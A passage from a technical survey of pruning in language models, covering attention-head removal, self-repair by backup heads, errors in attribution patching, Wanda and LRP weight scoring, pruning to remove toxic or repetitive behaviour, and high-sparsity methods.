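In language models, researchers have caught components compensating for one another, and the clearest cases involve attention heads. A language model holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention heads move information between these vectors. For the current token a head computes a query, and for each token it can read from it computes a key and a value. It compares the query with every key, turns the matches into attention weights, and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

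$$\mathrm{head}(q) = W_o \sum_i \alpha_i W_v x_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{(W_q q)^\top W_k x_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

Here $q$ is the vector of the current token, the $x_i$ are the vectors that token can attend to, the $W$ matrices hold the head's learned weights, and $d$ is a scaling constant. Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. A layer runs several heads in parallel and adds their outputs to the residual stream. Pruning a head deletes its matrices, which has the same effect as setting its output to zero.

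### Two studies from 2019

In 2019, two groups independently found that trained translation models could do without many of their heads. In these models, an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. Both groups measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) used LRP to score the 48 encoder heads of their model. They started the backward pass from the model's top-scoring next word, added up the relevance of each head's outputs, rescaled the sums within each layer and averaged them over a development set. In every layer, a few heads received far more relevance than the rest. Many of these had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject. One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words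 in the sentence.

Voita and colleagues did not prune by these scores. They multiplied the output of each head $i$ by a gate $g_i$ and continued training with a penalty on open gates. The number of open gates is not differentiable, so they made each gate random, with a distribution that can produce exactly 0 or exactly 1, and penalised the probability that it is not 0:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i \big(1 - P(g_i = 0)\big).$$

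A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. By the end of training, almost every gate was either reliably open or reliably closed, so the heads with closed gates could be removed. On one English–Russian dataset, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by only 0.15. On film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, removing 44 lowered it by 0.25.

The heads with recognisable functions were pruned last, which supports the LRP ranking. But the encoder kept training while the gates closed, and the remaining heads took over some functions of those that disappeared. Heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. Ten heads can therefore learn to do the work, but this does not show that the other 38 were idle. Pruning a trained model also worked better than training a smaller one from scratch. When Voita and colleagues pruned all three kinds of attention,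 from 144 heads to 26, BLEU fell from 29.6 to 28.90. A model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads reached only 28.41.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads from two models without retraining them. One was a translation model with 16 heads per attention layer. The other was BERT, a language model with 144 heads, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They first removed heads from the translation model one at a time. Only 8 of its 96 encoder heads changed BLEU by a statistically significant amount when removed, and for 4 of those 8, BLEU improved.

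To prune many heads at once, Michel and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a mask, normally 1, and scored the head by the gradient of the loss with respect to the mask. This is the gradient-times-activation score, which they averaged and rescaled layer by layer, as Molchanov and colleagues had done for image filters. By deleting the lowest-scoring heads first, they removed about 20% of a translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeably hurting performance. Performance dropped sharply when they removed more.

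Of the 96 encoder heads, 88 looked expendable when removed one at a time, but only about a fifth of all the model's heads were expendable together. The second figure also includes the attention from decoder to encoder, which tolerated pruning worst. Still, the gap remains within the encoder alone, where removing 80% of the heads lowered BLEU from about 36 to around 30.

Michel and colleagues also tried deleting heads in the order given by the one-at-a-time experiment. This worked less well than ordering them by gradient score, even though that score only estimates the effect of ablation. In the one-at-a-time experiment, each head was ablated while all the others were still in place.

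### Backup heads and self-repair

Later work on single behaviours showed what the other heads can do when one is missing. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads, completes sentences such as "After Anna and Paul sat down, Paul passed the salt to". The right answer is Anna, the name that appears only once. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and on these sentences the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's.

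Wang and colleagues found three heads in late layers that copy the right name to the output, which they called name movers. When they replaced the outputs of all three with averages over sentences with unrelated names, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads further on had begun to write the name, and they labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might make it more robust to missing parts.

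A model can compensate for a removed attention layer even if it was trained without dropout. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family by ablating one whole attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and later feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

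The second mechanism also operates between heads. GPT-2 small has two late heads that lower the logit of whatever name the name movers copy. When the name movers are ablated, these two heads have less copying to counteract, so they subtract less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair to them.

Self-repair is the general term for this compensation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads on ordinary text. They used a head's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, leaving aside anything later layers do with that output. If nothing reacted to an ablation, the logit would change by exactly the change in direct effect, so they defined

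$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B, an open research model, showed this pattern across a million tokens of text. Later components usually replaced only part of a head's contribution, but the amount for the same head ranged from nothing on some tokens to more than the full contribution on others.

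Some of it comes from plain arithmetic. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the divisor shrinks from $S$ to $S'$ and everything that remains is scaled up. For a head in the last layer of a model like Pythia, where no other component comes after it,

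$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat the number as a rough guide.

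Pruning a head by zeroing it disturbs the LayerNorm divisor more than other kinds of ablation do. Rushing and Nanda examined the tokens on which one head in the small model Pythia-160M contributed most. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. For another head in the same model, zeroing sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been adding to it.

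Individual neurons also do some of the repair. In Llama-7B, the strongest repairer among the 11,008 neurons in the last feed-forward block compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But the repairing neurons change from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers of a given head on more than 16% of the tokens examined. An engineer therefore cannot make a short, fixed list of backup neurons to protect.

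### From self-repair to a wrong deletion

Self-repair can mislead a pruner. Suppose head A adds 3.0 to the logit of the right answer, while head B adds nothing when A is working but adds 2.8 when A is missing.

1. The pruner ablates A. B steps in, the logit falls by 0.2, and A gets a score of 0.2.
2. The pruner restores A and ablates B. Nothing changes, so B gets a score of 0.
3. Both heads are near the bottom of the ranking, and one-shot pruning deletes both.
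4. The logit falls by 3.0, where the two scores added up to 0.2.

The two units that back each other up in the earlier example cause the same error, but both are active. B is silent on every input where A works, so checking its activity would not reveal its backup role either.

| Score | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 3.0 | 0 |
| Ablation in the intact model | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ablation after A has gone | – | 2.8 |
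| Shapley value | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Ranking by direct effect correctly keeps A and deletes B here, but it fails for heads that work only through other heads. GPT-2 small has four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. They affect the output mainly through the name movers, so a ranking by direct effect would put them far too low. Gradient-times-activation gives B a score of 0 because B's output is 0. A's score depends on how smoothly B responds to changes in A. McGrath and colleagues found the compensation to be roughly linear, in which case the gradient already includes it and A's score is also too low. Rescoring after each deletion does prevent both heads from being deleted, since B's ablation score rises to 2.8 once A is gone.

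Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may explain why Michel and colleagues could remove single heads with so little loss of performance. Ordinary redundancy, in which several heads always do the same thing, would produce the same result, and the 2019 experiments cannot distinguish the two explanations. Rushing and Nanda still see some use in ablation scores, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they stay at the top of the ranking even when self-repair hides a large fraction of their effect. The errors fall on borderline heads. These errors matter less for finding the most important heads than for pruning, which requires choosing among the borderline ones. Rushing and Nanda also noticed that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token or continue a repeated sequence, did not seem to be repaired.

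### Attribution patching and what it misses

On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a 70-billion-weight Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Ablating that many one by one is impractical, so interpretability researchers use attribution patching, a gradient shortcut. It approximates activation patching, an ablation that replaces a component's value $n$ on one prompt with its value $n'$ on a contrasting prompt. The estimate is

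$$\hat I(n) = (n' - n)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}.$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component at once. If $n'$ is zero, the formula becomes gradient times activation with the sign reversed, so the mask score of Michel and colleagues is a special case. The estimate's errors are therefore relevant to pruning too. Kramár and colleagues were most concerned with false negatives, which are components that matter but get a tiny estimate, so a pruner would delete them.

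Saturated attention weights cause one kind of false negative. If only one key changes, the attention weight on its token is an S-shaped function of the match between key and query that is flat at both ends. Suppose the contrasting prompt lowers the match from 10 to −2, which lowers the weight from 0.99995 to 0.12. The weight falls by 0.88, but extrapolating from the slope at the starting point gives a fall of 0.0005. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the softmax exactly with the changed key or query and using the gradient only from the attention weights onward. For all keys and queries together, this takes less computation than two forward passes.

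The other kind arises when a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the linear approximation overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, putting it at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, which is 90% too low. Self-repair creates this situation because later layers counteract the head's contribution.

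Kramár and colleagues correct for cancellation with GradDrop, which runs one backward pass per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute estimates. If one layer carries the whole indirect effect, the pass that blocks it gives 1.00. In a 12-layer model, the average in this example is 0.10. The exact match is a coincidence, but a component with a large direct effect can no longer be overlooked. GradDrop may also offset some of the distortion from self-repair, since one of the averaged passes blocks the gradient through the layer that compensates.

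On Pythia models of up to 12 billion weights, attribution patching found the most important components with far fewer passes than the alternatives, and the corrections reduced the misses further. In the plotted example, most of the gain for attention came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop fixed the worst misses among neurons on single prompts but helped less on averages over many prompts, because cancellation depends on the prompt. The softmax correction therefore matters more for pruning, which uses averaged scores. But it applies to keys and queries, while pruning removes the head's whole output, which reaches a softmax only in later layers.

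Those later layers are the main source of error, according to Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They compared the curvature at a component's own activation function with the curvature of the whole network's response. The second was between 2 and 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Their correction adds the second-order term for the whole network,

$$\hat\Delta = g^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H \delta,$$

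where $\delta$ is the change in the component's output, $g$ the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. One extra backward pass gives $H\delta$ without constructing $H$. For large changes, they split $\delta$ into several steps and correct at each one. The table gives the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
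|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction nearly eliminates the error on some tasks but hardly changes it on factual recall, where about half the range remains. On Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and increases the error. The ranking can matter more than the average error. Attribution patching ranked one GPT-2 head 27th when it was 7th by true effect, underestimating that effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved the head up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also use the ratio of the second-order term to the first-order estimate as a warning sign. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components and caught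 89% of those with errors above 50%, although most of the flagged components were false alarms.

Actual ablations can also correct the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the estimates' errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign. They measure a small sample of components exactly, shift all the other estimates by the sample's median error, and use their remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the error by 17% to 26% compared with using every measurement on the components with the largest estimates. For effects averaged over many prompts, which are closer to what a pruner needs, they learned each head's typical error from a few calibration prompts. On factual completion, this cut the error in the averages by 75% to 79%.

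All of these corrections try to estimate the effect of ablating one component in an otherwise intact model, so even a perfect correction would give head A a score of 0.2 and head B a score of 0. Zhang and Wang note that joint changes add a term $\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\delta_j$ for each pair of components, so the number of terms grows with the square of the number of components.

### Removing heads from newer models

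Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head, so a pruner must remove the whole group. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) scores each group by the model's perplexity on a single text sequence with that group removed. Because rescoring after every deletion would take too much computation, the method removes several groups per round, as many as one original attention layer contains. Rescoring between rounds protects a backup head if the head it compensates for was removed in an earlier round. If both heads rank near the bottom in the same round, as A and B do, both can be removed.

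Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, select heads by position and prune only in a model's higher layers. They then rescale the token vectors, because removing heads changes their size. This change in size also produces part of self-repair, through layer normalisation. On four models of 7 to 9 billion weights, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and across 27 datasets, their method outperformed earlier structured pruning methods, with the largest gains on tasks that require generating text. It may have succeeded partly because many heads in higher layers are repaired, as Rushing and Nanda observed, or because fewer later components depend on a head near the output.

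Other recent methods try to identify heads that do nothing useful. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) scores heads by the size of gradient matrices instead of by attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) bases its pruning on "sink" heads, which put nearly all their attention on the first token. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to read still has to attend somewhere. The sink pattern is weak evidence that a head is useless, because a backup head or a specialist could show the same pattern on text that never triggers it.

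*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) estimates theoretically how many heads can be removed from a model. In its simplified model, the data contain $F$ hidden features and the network has $H$ heads. With modified softmax functions that let irrelevant heads attend less, about $H - F$ heads can be removed without much loss, leaving roughly one per feature. The experiment removes heads one after another and rescales the output each time. Applying the result to a real language model would require knowing $F$, and the functions of heads in real models are less separate. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites evidence that a head's effect can depend on context and on the other heads present. The evidence comes from Nam and colleagues, who learned gates over heads to identify which ones help and which interfere.

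## Single weights in language models

Pruning can also remove individual weights rather than whole heads. The simplest method is to remove the smallest weights, which worked fairly well on small image classifiers but fails on large language models even when only half of the weights are deleted. Hatefi and colleagues (2025) extended LRP from image classifiers to language models and used it to prune single weights without any retraining. They mainly compared it with Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input.

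### Weight size times input size

Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.1 on an input of 50 and a weight of 2 on an input of 0.5. The two contribute 5 and 1 to the unit's sum, so deleting the larger weight does less damage. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, designed Wanda for this situation, which is common in language models. In models above roughly 6 billion weights, a few positions in the token vectors hold values about 100 times larger than the rest, and the model predicts much worse without them. Wanda's score for the weight $w_{ij}$ from input $i$ to output unit $j$ is

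$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}|\,\sqrt{\sum_t a_i(t)^2},$$

where $a_i(t)$ is the value of the input on token $t$ of the calibration set. One forward pass supplies all the inputs.

Deleting $w_{ij}$ alone changes the output of unit $j$ on token $t$ by exactly $w_{ij}\,a_i(t)$, so the square of Wanda's score is the total squared change in that output over all tokens. For a single weight, this is an exact ablation measured at the unit's output rather than at the model's loss. Sun and colleagues describe Wanda as Optimal Brain Damage applied to each unit separately. SparseGPT, a slightly older method, also accounts for how the inputs vary together and adjusts the surviving weights. With half the weights of LLaMA-7B deleted, the two methods gave nearly the same perplexity, 7.26 for Wanda and 7.22 for SparseGPT. Computing the scores took 0.54 seconds with Wanda and 203 seconds with SparseGPT.

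The weights that feed one output unit form a row of the weight matrix. Wanda compares weights only with others in their row and deletes the same percentage of every row. On LLaMA-7B, Sun and colleagues found that this worked better than ranking weights across a whole layer, even though it leaves fewer choices of what to prune. Wanda's perplexity was 7.26 within rows and 7.95 across the layer (lower is better). Pruning by weight size also did better within rows, with a perplexity of 13.41 against 17.29. Sun and colleagues conclude that language models need an even pruning rate across outputs, and they found no such benefit in image classifiers.

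Wanda's score gives another reason to rank weights within each row. It measures a change on the scale of one unit's output, so a layer-wide ranking would prune weights first from units with small outputs, even if later layers depend on those units.

### How relevance reaches a single weight

When LRP divides the relevance $R_j$ of a unit among the units below, each share travels along one weight:

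$$R_{w_{ij}} = \frac{a_i\, w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j.$$

Hatefi and colleagues treated each of these shares as the relevance of its weight, instead of adding them up for each neuron. They used the basic rule with a small constant in the denominator, plus a variant of LRP for attention layers. They averaged each weight's relevance over the reference text, ranked the weights in each row by the absolute value of that average, and deleted the lower half.

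The reference text was 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, a large collection of web pages, and they repeated the experiment with three random draws. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles and average accuracy on seven tasks, such as science questions and sentence completion, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Method, 50% of weights deleted | Perplexity: TinyLlama | Perplexity: Llama-2-7B | Perplexity: Llama-3-8B | Accuracy (%): TinyLlama | Accuracy (%): Llama-2-7B | Accuracy (%): Llama-3-8B |
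|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 7.98 | 5.48 | 6.13 | 48.74 | 59.67 | 63.91 |
| Weight size | 24.42 | 16.13 | 206.82 | 41.38 | 51.26 | 38.77 |
| Wanda | 11.52 | 6.94 | 9.86 | 45.46 | 55.92 | 57.07 |
| LRP | 11.85 | 7.14 | 9.82 | 44.71 | 54.72 | 55.18 |

Wanda and LRP, the two scores that use sample text, both beat weight size by a wide margin, which is largest on Llama-3-8B. Wanda is ahead of LRP in five of the six comparisons. The exception is perplexity on Llama-3-8B, where LRP's lead of 0.04 is within the margin of error. Wanda's accuracy lead on the same model is almost two points, well outside the margin of error.

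With either method, Llama-3-8B loses between 7 and 9 points of accuracy when half its weights are removed. Larger models lose less accuracy from the same cut. In Sun and colleagues' tests, pruning 50% of the weights with Wanda lowered accuracy from 59.71% to 56.24% on Llama-2-7B but only from 67.08% to 67.03% on Llama-2-70B.

### Why one forward pass is enough

LRP uses more information than Wanda because its backward pass starts from the model's answer, but ranking within rows discards most of that extra information. On any one token, the factor $R_j/z_j$ is the same for every weight in row $j$, so LRP and Wanda both rank the weights by $|a_i w_{ij}|$ and delete the same ones. Similarly, when the pruner compares weights that share an input, $a_i$ is the same for all of them and can't change their order. When Sun and colleagues tried this, Wanda, SparseGPT and plain weight size all produced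 the same pruned model, with a perplexity of 8.86.

The two scores can differ within a row only because they combine tokens differently. Added up over the calibration set, LRP's score is

$$\Big|\, w_{ij} \sum_t a_i(t)\, \frac{R_j(t)}{z_j(t)} \Big|.$$

The factor $R_j(t)/z_j(t)$ gives more weight to tokens on which unit $j$ mattered for the answer, which should help. However, its sign can change from one token to the next, and it becomes very large when $z_j$ is near zero. Suppose an input equals 1 on two tokens, its weight is 1, and the factor is 1 on the first token and −0.9 on the second. The terms nearly cancel, so LRP's score is 0.1. A second input in the same row has the same weight but equals 0.2 on the first token and 0 on the second, so its score is 0.2. LRP would therefore delete the first connection, even though it is stronger. Wanda squares the inputs before adding them, so nothing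 cancels, and it scores the two connections 1.41 and 0.2.

This probably explains why LRP benefits from more reference text. Erratic terms average out slowly, whereas the typical size of an input can be estimated from little text. With Wanda, Sun and colleagues got a perplexity of 7.66 from a single passage, close to the 7.26 they got from 128. In Hatefi and colleagues' tests on TinyLlama, LRP was unstable with few samples but improved steadily with more. With 8,192 passages it reached a perplexity of 11.35, better than Wanda's 11.52 with 128. They could not run Wanda on more than 1,024 passages because its standard implementation ran out of memory.

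The gain is small given the extra time and memory LRP needs. LRP took about 5 seconds per passage and 60 gigabytes of graphics memory, while Wanda took about 1 second and 5 gigabytes. At those speeds, scoring with LRP's 8,192 passages takes more than eleven hours, and scoring with Wanda's 128 takes about two minutes.

Experiments with gradient scores support the idea that pruning suffers when positive and negative scores cancel. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned Llama-2-7B by weight size times gradient, with some retraining. At 50% sparsity, perplexity was 6.66 when they took the absolute value of the gradient on each small batch before averaging, but 9.31 when they averaged first. Weight size alone gave 6.71. Molchanov and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about filters in image networks ten years earlier. *Prune Gradually*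 does not test LRP, and Hatefi and colleagues averaged signed relevance, so it is unclear whether LRP would need less text if absolute values were taken before averaging.

### When rows compete with one another

If ranking weights within a row cancels what the backward pass adds, the backward pass should help when rows compete over how many weights to keep. *F-WANDA* (2026) keeps Wanda's ranking within rows but uses one extra backward pass to decide how many weights each row keeps. On MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark, Llama-2-7B scored 1.6 percentage points higher with this method than with Wanda. Some graphics chips can speed up models in which two of every four neighbouring weights are removed. This pattern fixes how many weights each row keeps, so F-WANDA becomes identical to Wanda.

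The difference is much larger when the pruner deletes entire rows. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) set the lowest-scoring 30% of rows in LLaMA-3.1-8B to zero, without repairing the model afterwards. Perplexity rose to 98 with integrated gradients, 830 with LRP, and about 360,000 with Wanda's scores summed over each row. None of these models is usable, but the ordering is clear. Wanda fails because, as its design suggests, it scores weights by their effect on a unit's output, and a large change in that output need not matter to the rest of the model.

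In their audit, Eswar and colleagues also found that a score can consistently produce the same wrong ranking. They compared each method's ranking from 8 passages with its ranking from 128. Wanda's rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.9998) and LRP's changed the most of any method (0.913), yet LRP's choices were far better.

Gradients are a less reliable guide to how much to prune from each layer. *PALS* (2026) let the pruning rate vary by up to five percentage points between layers. Setting the rates by gradient size gave a perplexity of 47.32, and setting them by weight times gradient gave 38.61, while random rates gave 24.37. *PALS* speculates that the cause is two known weaknesses of gradient scores, which shrink once a layer has finished learning and describe only tiny changes.

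### A subnetwork for one task

LRP did better than Wanda when Hatefi and colleagues looked for a circuit, a part of the network that is enough to produce one behaviour. They used OPT-125M, an open model with 125 million weights, and the task from the study of backup heads, which is to complete a sentence with the name that appears only once. They scored the model's components on 128 such sentences, then deleted the lowest-scoring ones first and tracked accuracy on the task. With a better scoring method, more components can be deleted before accuracy drops. They repeated the test with six sets of sentences.

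Pruning single weights from the feed-forward blocks by LRP or Wanda scores left much smaller circuits than pruning by gradients or activations, and LRP's were the smallest. Wanda worked best when weights were ranked within each row, while LRP and gradients worked best when all weights in the model were ranked together. This agrees with the algebra, since a model-wide ranking is where LRP's backward pass can make a difference. LRP's high scores are also concentrated on a smaller share of the weights than Wanda's.

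Deleting whole neurons gave larger circuits, and LRP's were again the smallest. No method could remove many attention heads before accuracy fell. Wanda can't score heads because it scores individual weights.

*Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022) had already pruned by task. It scored neurons by attribution for each task and deleted the lowest-scoring ones without training, which beat other scoring methods in most cases. Hatefi and colleagues work at the finer level of single weights. Because their circuit consists of weights, it is the same for every input, while most circuit-finding methods trace the flow of information through one particular sentence.

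The weights that survive pruning are sufficient for the task, but the intact model may also rely on others. For example, backup heads have little relevance while the main heads work, so pruning by relevance would remove them early and leave them out of the resulting circuit.

### Deleting unwanted behaviour

Hatefi and colleagues also turned the method around to remove behaviour. They collected 93 prompts to which OPT-125M replied with highly toxic text, rated at least 0.9 out of 1 by an automatic toxicity classifier. They computed relevance on these prompts and on 128 general passages, and gave each component the difference:

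$$R^{\text{diff}} = R^{\text{general}} - R^{\text{toxic}}.$$

The method prunes the components with the lowest differences first, since they matter most for the toxic replies relative to general text. Deleting 100 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the first layer of each feed-forward block, clearly lowered the average toxicity of the replies and left perplexity on Wikipedia text unchanged. Deleting the same number of neurons chosen by gradients or Wanda helped less.

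The same procedure reduced repetition. ChatGPT generated prompts intended to make the model repeat itself, and the procedure used the 53 for which fewer than half of the tokens in the model's reply were distinct. Deleting about 7,000 weights, or 0.03% of those in the same layers, made the replies more varied with little effect on perplexity.

The toxicity result is weaker than it looks because Hatefi and colleagues measured toxicity on the same prompts they had used to choose the neurons, and had selected those prompts for their extreme scores. Almost any disturbance to the model would change the replies and lower the average. The comparison with Wanda and gradients guards against this, because the deletions chosen by those methods also disturbed the model, but it does not show how the edited model behaves on new prompts. Individual replies varied a good deal, and some hardly improved.

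Eswar and colleagues ran stricter controls on a related task. To make four chat models refuse requests involving hate and crime, they zeroed rows selected by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones. The models also refused on separate test sets, while zeroing random rows from the same layers had little effect. LRP and integrated gradients both worked, even though their top-ranked rows had little overlap. The selected rows are therefore only one of several sets that can be zeroed to produce refusals. Similarly, in the small image experiments, LRP and weight size identified different sets of neurons that could be removed.

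Subtracting the two relevance scores can remove neurons that general text depends on. Suppose one neuron has a relevance of 5 on general text and 6 on toxic text, and another has 0 and 0.5. Their differences are −1 and −0.5, so the method deletes the first neuron before the second, although the first matters far more for general text. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) avoids this by keeping two scores for each weight. The pruning score is signed and estimates whether deleting the weight would suppress the target behaviour. The preservation score ignores the sign and estimates how much the deletion would disturb behaviour worth keeping. Both are first-order estimates for one weight at a time and, according to the paper, become less accurate when many weights are deleted together.

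Hatefi and colleagues say their approach depends mainly on the reference samples. These have to isolate the unwanted behaviour without also drawing on general abilities, and there is no principled way yet to construct such a set. They found no general rule for choosing between neurons and single weights, and results varied with layer type. They also note that ranking within rows, which they adopted from Wanda, may not be the best choice for LRP. A method that locates the components behind harmful output could also help someone amplify it.

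### Beyond half of the weights

For compression, scores computed only once stop working soon after 50% sparsity. When Llama-2-7B is pruned with Wanda, its perplexity rises from about 7 at 50% sparsity to 77 at 70% and 6,477 at 90%. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Frontier*, trace this to the way one-shot methods prune layer by layer, making each pruned layer reproduce its original output as closely as possible. Small errors in each layer compound. The requirement is also stricter than necessary, because a good sparse model can have different intermediate values from the original, and meeting it does not guarantee a low loss.

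*QK-Wanda* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) changes Wanda's score to account for the way queries and keys multiply each other in attention. At 50% sparsity, this cut the error in reproducing those products by 60% on average, but the improvement in the pruned models varied by model.

Lee and colleagues' own method, ELSA, drops the layer-by-layer target and trains the weights on the model's actual loss while pulling them toward a sparse version, so the selection of weights changes during training. It reaches 90% sparsity but needs several extra copies of the model in memory.

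Randrianantenaina and colleagues published a lighter method, ETAPS, in October 2026. It deletes weights in up to 32 stages. With a final sparsity of $S$ and $P$ stages, the sparsity after stage $i$ is

$$S_i = S\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{i}{P}\right)^3\right],$$

so the early cuts are large and the late ones small. Between cuts, ETAPS trains a small subset of the weights, about 1.2% of them in Llama-2-7B, to repair the damage. The gradients from this training also supply the score for the next cut, which is the weight's current size times its average absolute gradient. All weights in the model compete in one ranking.

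ETAPS therefore still uses an attribution score to choose what to delete. The experiments below separate the effect of scoring repeatedly from the effect of repair. They measure the perplexity of Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia text, which is 5.47 for the intact model. Wanda's figure at 50% comes from Hatefi and colleagues, whose intact model had almost the same perplexity.

| Procedure | 50% deleted | 70% deleted | 90% deleted |
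|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, one cut, no training | 6.94 | 77.08 | 6,477 |
| ETAPS score, many cuts, no training | 8.31 | 22.52 | 463 |
| ETAPS score, one cut, then training | 6.54 | 11.47 | 34.17 |
| ETAPS score, many cuts with training between | 6.66 | 10.99 | 20.98 |

At 50% sparsity, pruning once and then training works as well as pruning gradually. Wanda without training does almost as well, and it beats eight rounds of gradient scoring without training. A better one-shot score could therefore improve results only a little at this level, which fits the narrow gap between Wanda and LRP.

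Keeping perplexity low after pruning 90% of the weights requires both repeated cuts and retraining. Scoring the weights again after each cut, without any training, leaves a perplexity of 463. Making a single 90% cut with Wanda and then retraining all the surviving weights brings it down only to 31.27. Four stages of cutting and training reach 22.04, which is most of the benefit of 32 stages.

The scoring formula also matters more at high sparsity. When Randrianantenaina and colleagues replaced their score with weight size alone and kept the schedule and training the same, perplexity barely changed at 50% sparsity but rose from 20.98 to 32.64 at 90%.

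ETAPS needs much more text and computing than a one-shot score such as Wanda. It trains on about 67 million tokens, 256 times as many as Wanda uses, and takes 1.66 hours on one graphics card instead of less than a minute. But high sparsity now brings real savings, which weakens the old objection that scattered zeros don't speed anything up. Randrianantenaina and colleagues cite software that runs a 90%-sparse Llama-2-7B on an ordinary graphics card with 2.5 times lower delay and 4.6 times less memory than the unpruned model.

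The 90%-sparse model is still badly damaged. Its average accuracy on the seven tasks is 38.84%, against 60.21% for the intact model and 32.62% for the model ruined by Wanda pruning. It has therefore lost about three quarters of the intact model's lead over the Wanda model. At 70% sparsity, the model pruned with ETAPS averages 49.19%. Randrianantenaina and colleagues ran each experiment once, on models from 2024 or earlier, and did not test reasoning, open-ended writing or whether safety training survives pruning.

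## Whole layers

A layer of a language model, which some papers call a block, consists of a set of attention heads and the feed-forward network that follows them. Deleting a layer removes all its weights and computation. Current open models have about 30 to 80 layers, and since 2024 several groups have deleted a quarter to a half of a model's layers.

### Why a model can lose a layer

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the running total that the model keeps for every token. If $x_\ell$ is the stream entering layer $\ell$ and $f_\ell$ is the layer's computation, then

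$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_\ell f_\ell(x_\ell).$$

Deleting a layer removes one term from the sum, and the next layer receives $x_\ell$ instead of $x_{\ell+1}$. In a network without the running total, the next layer would receive an input unlike any it received in training.

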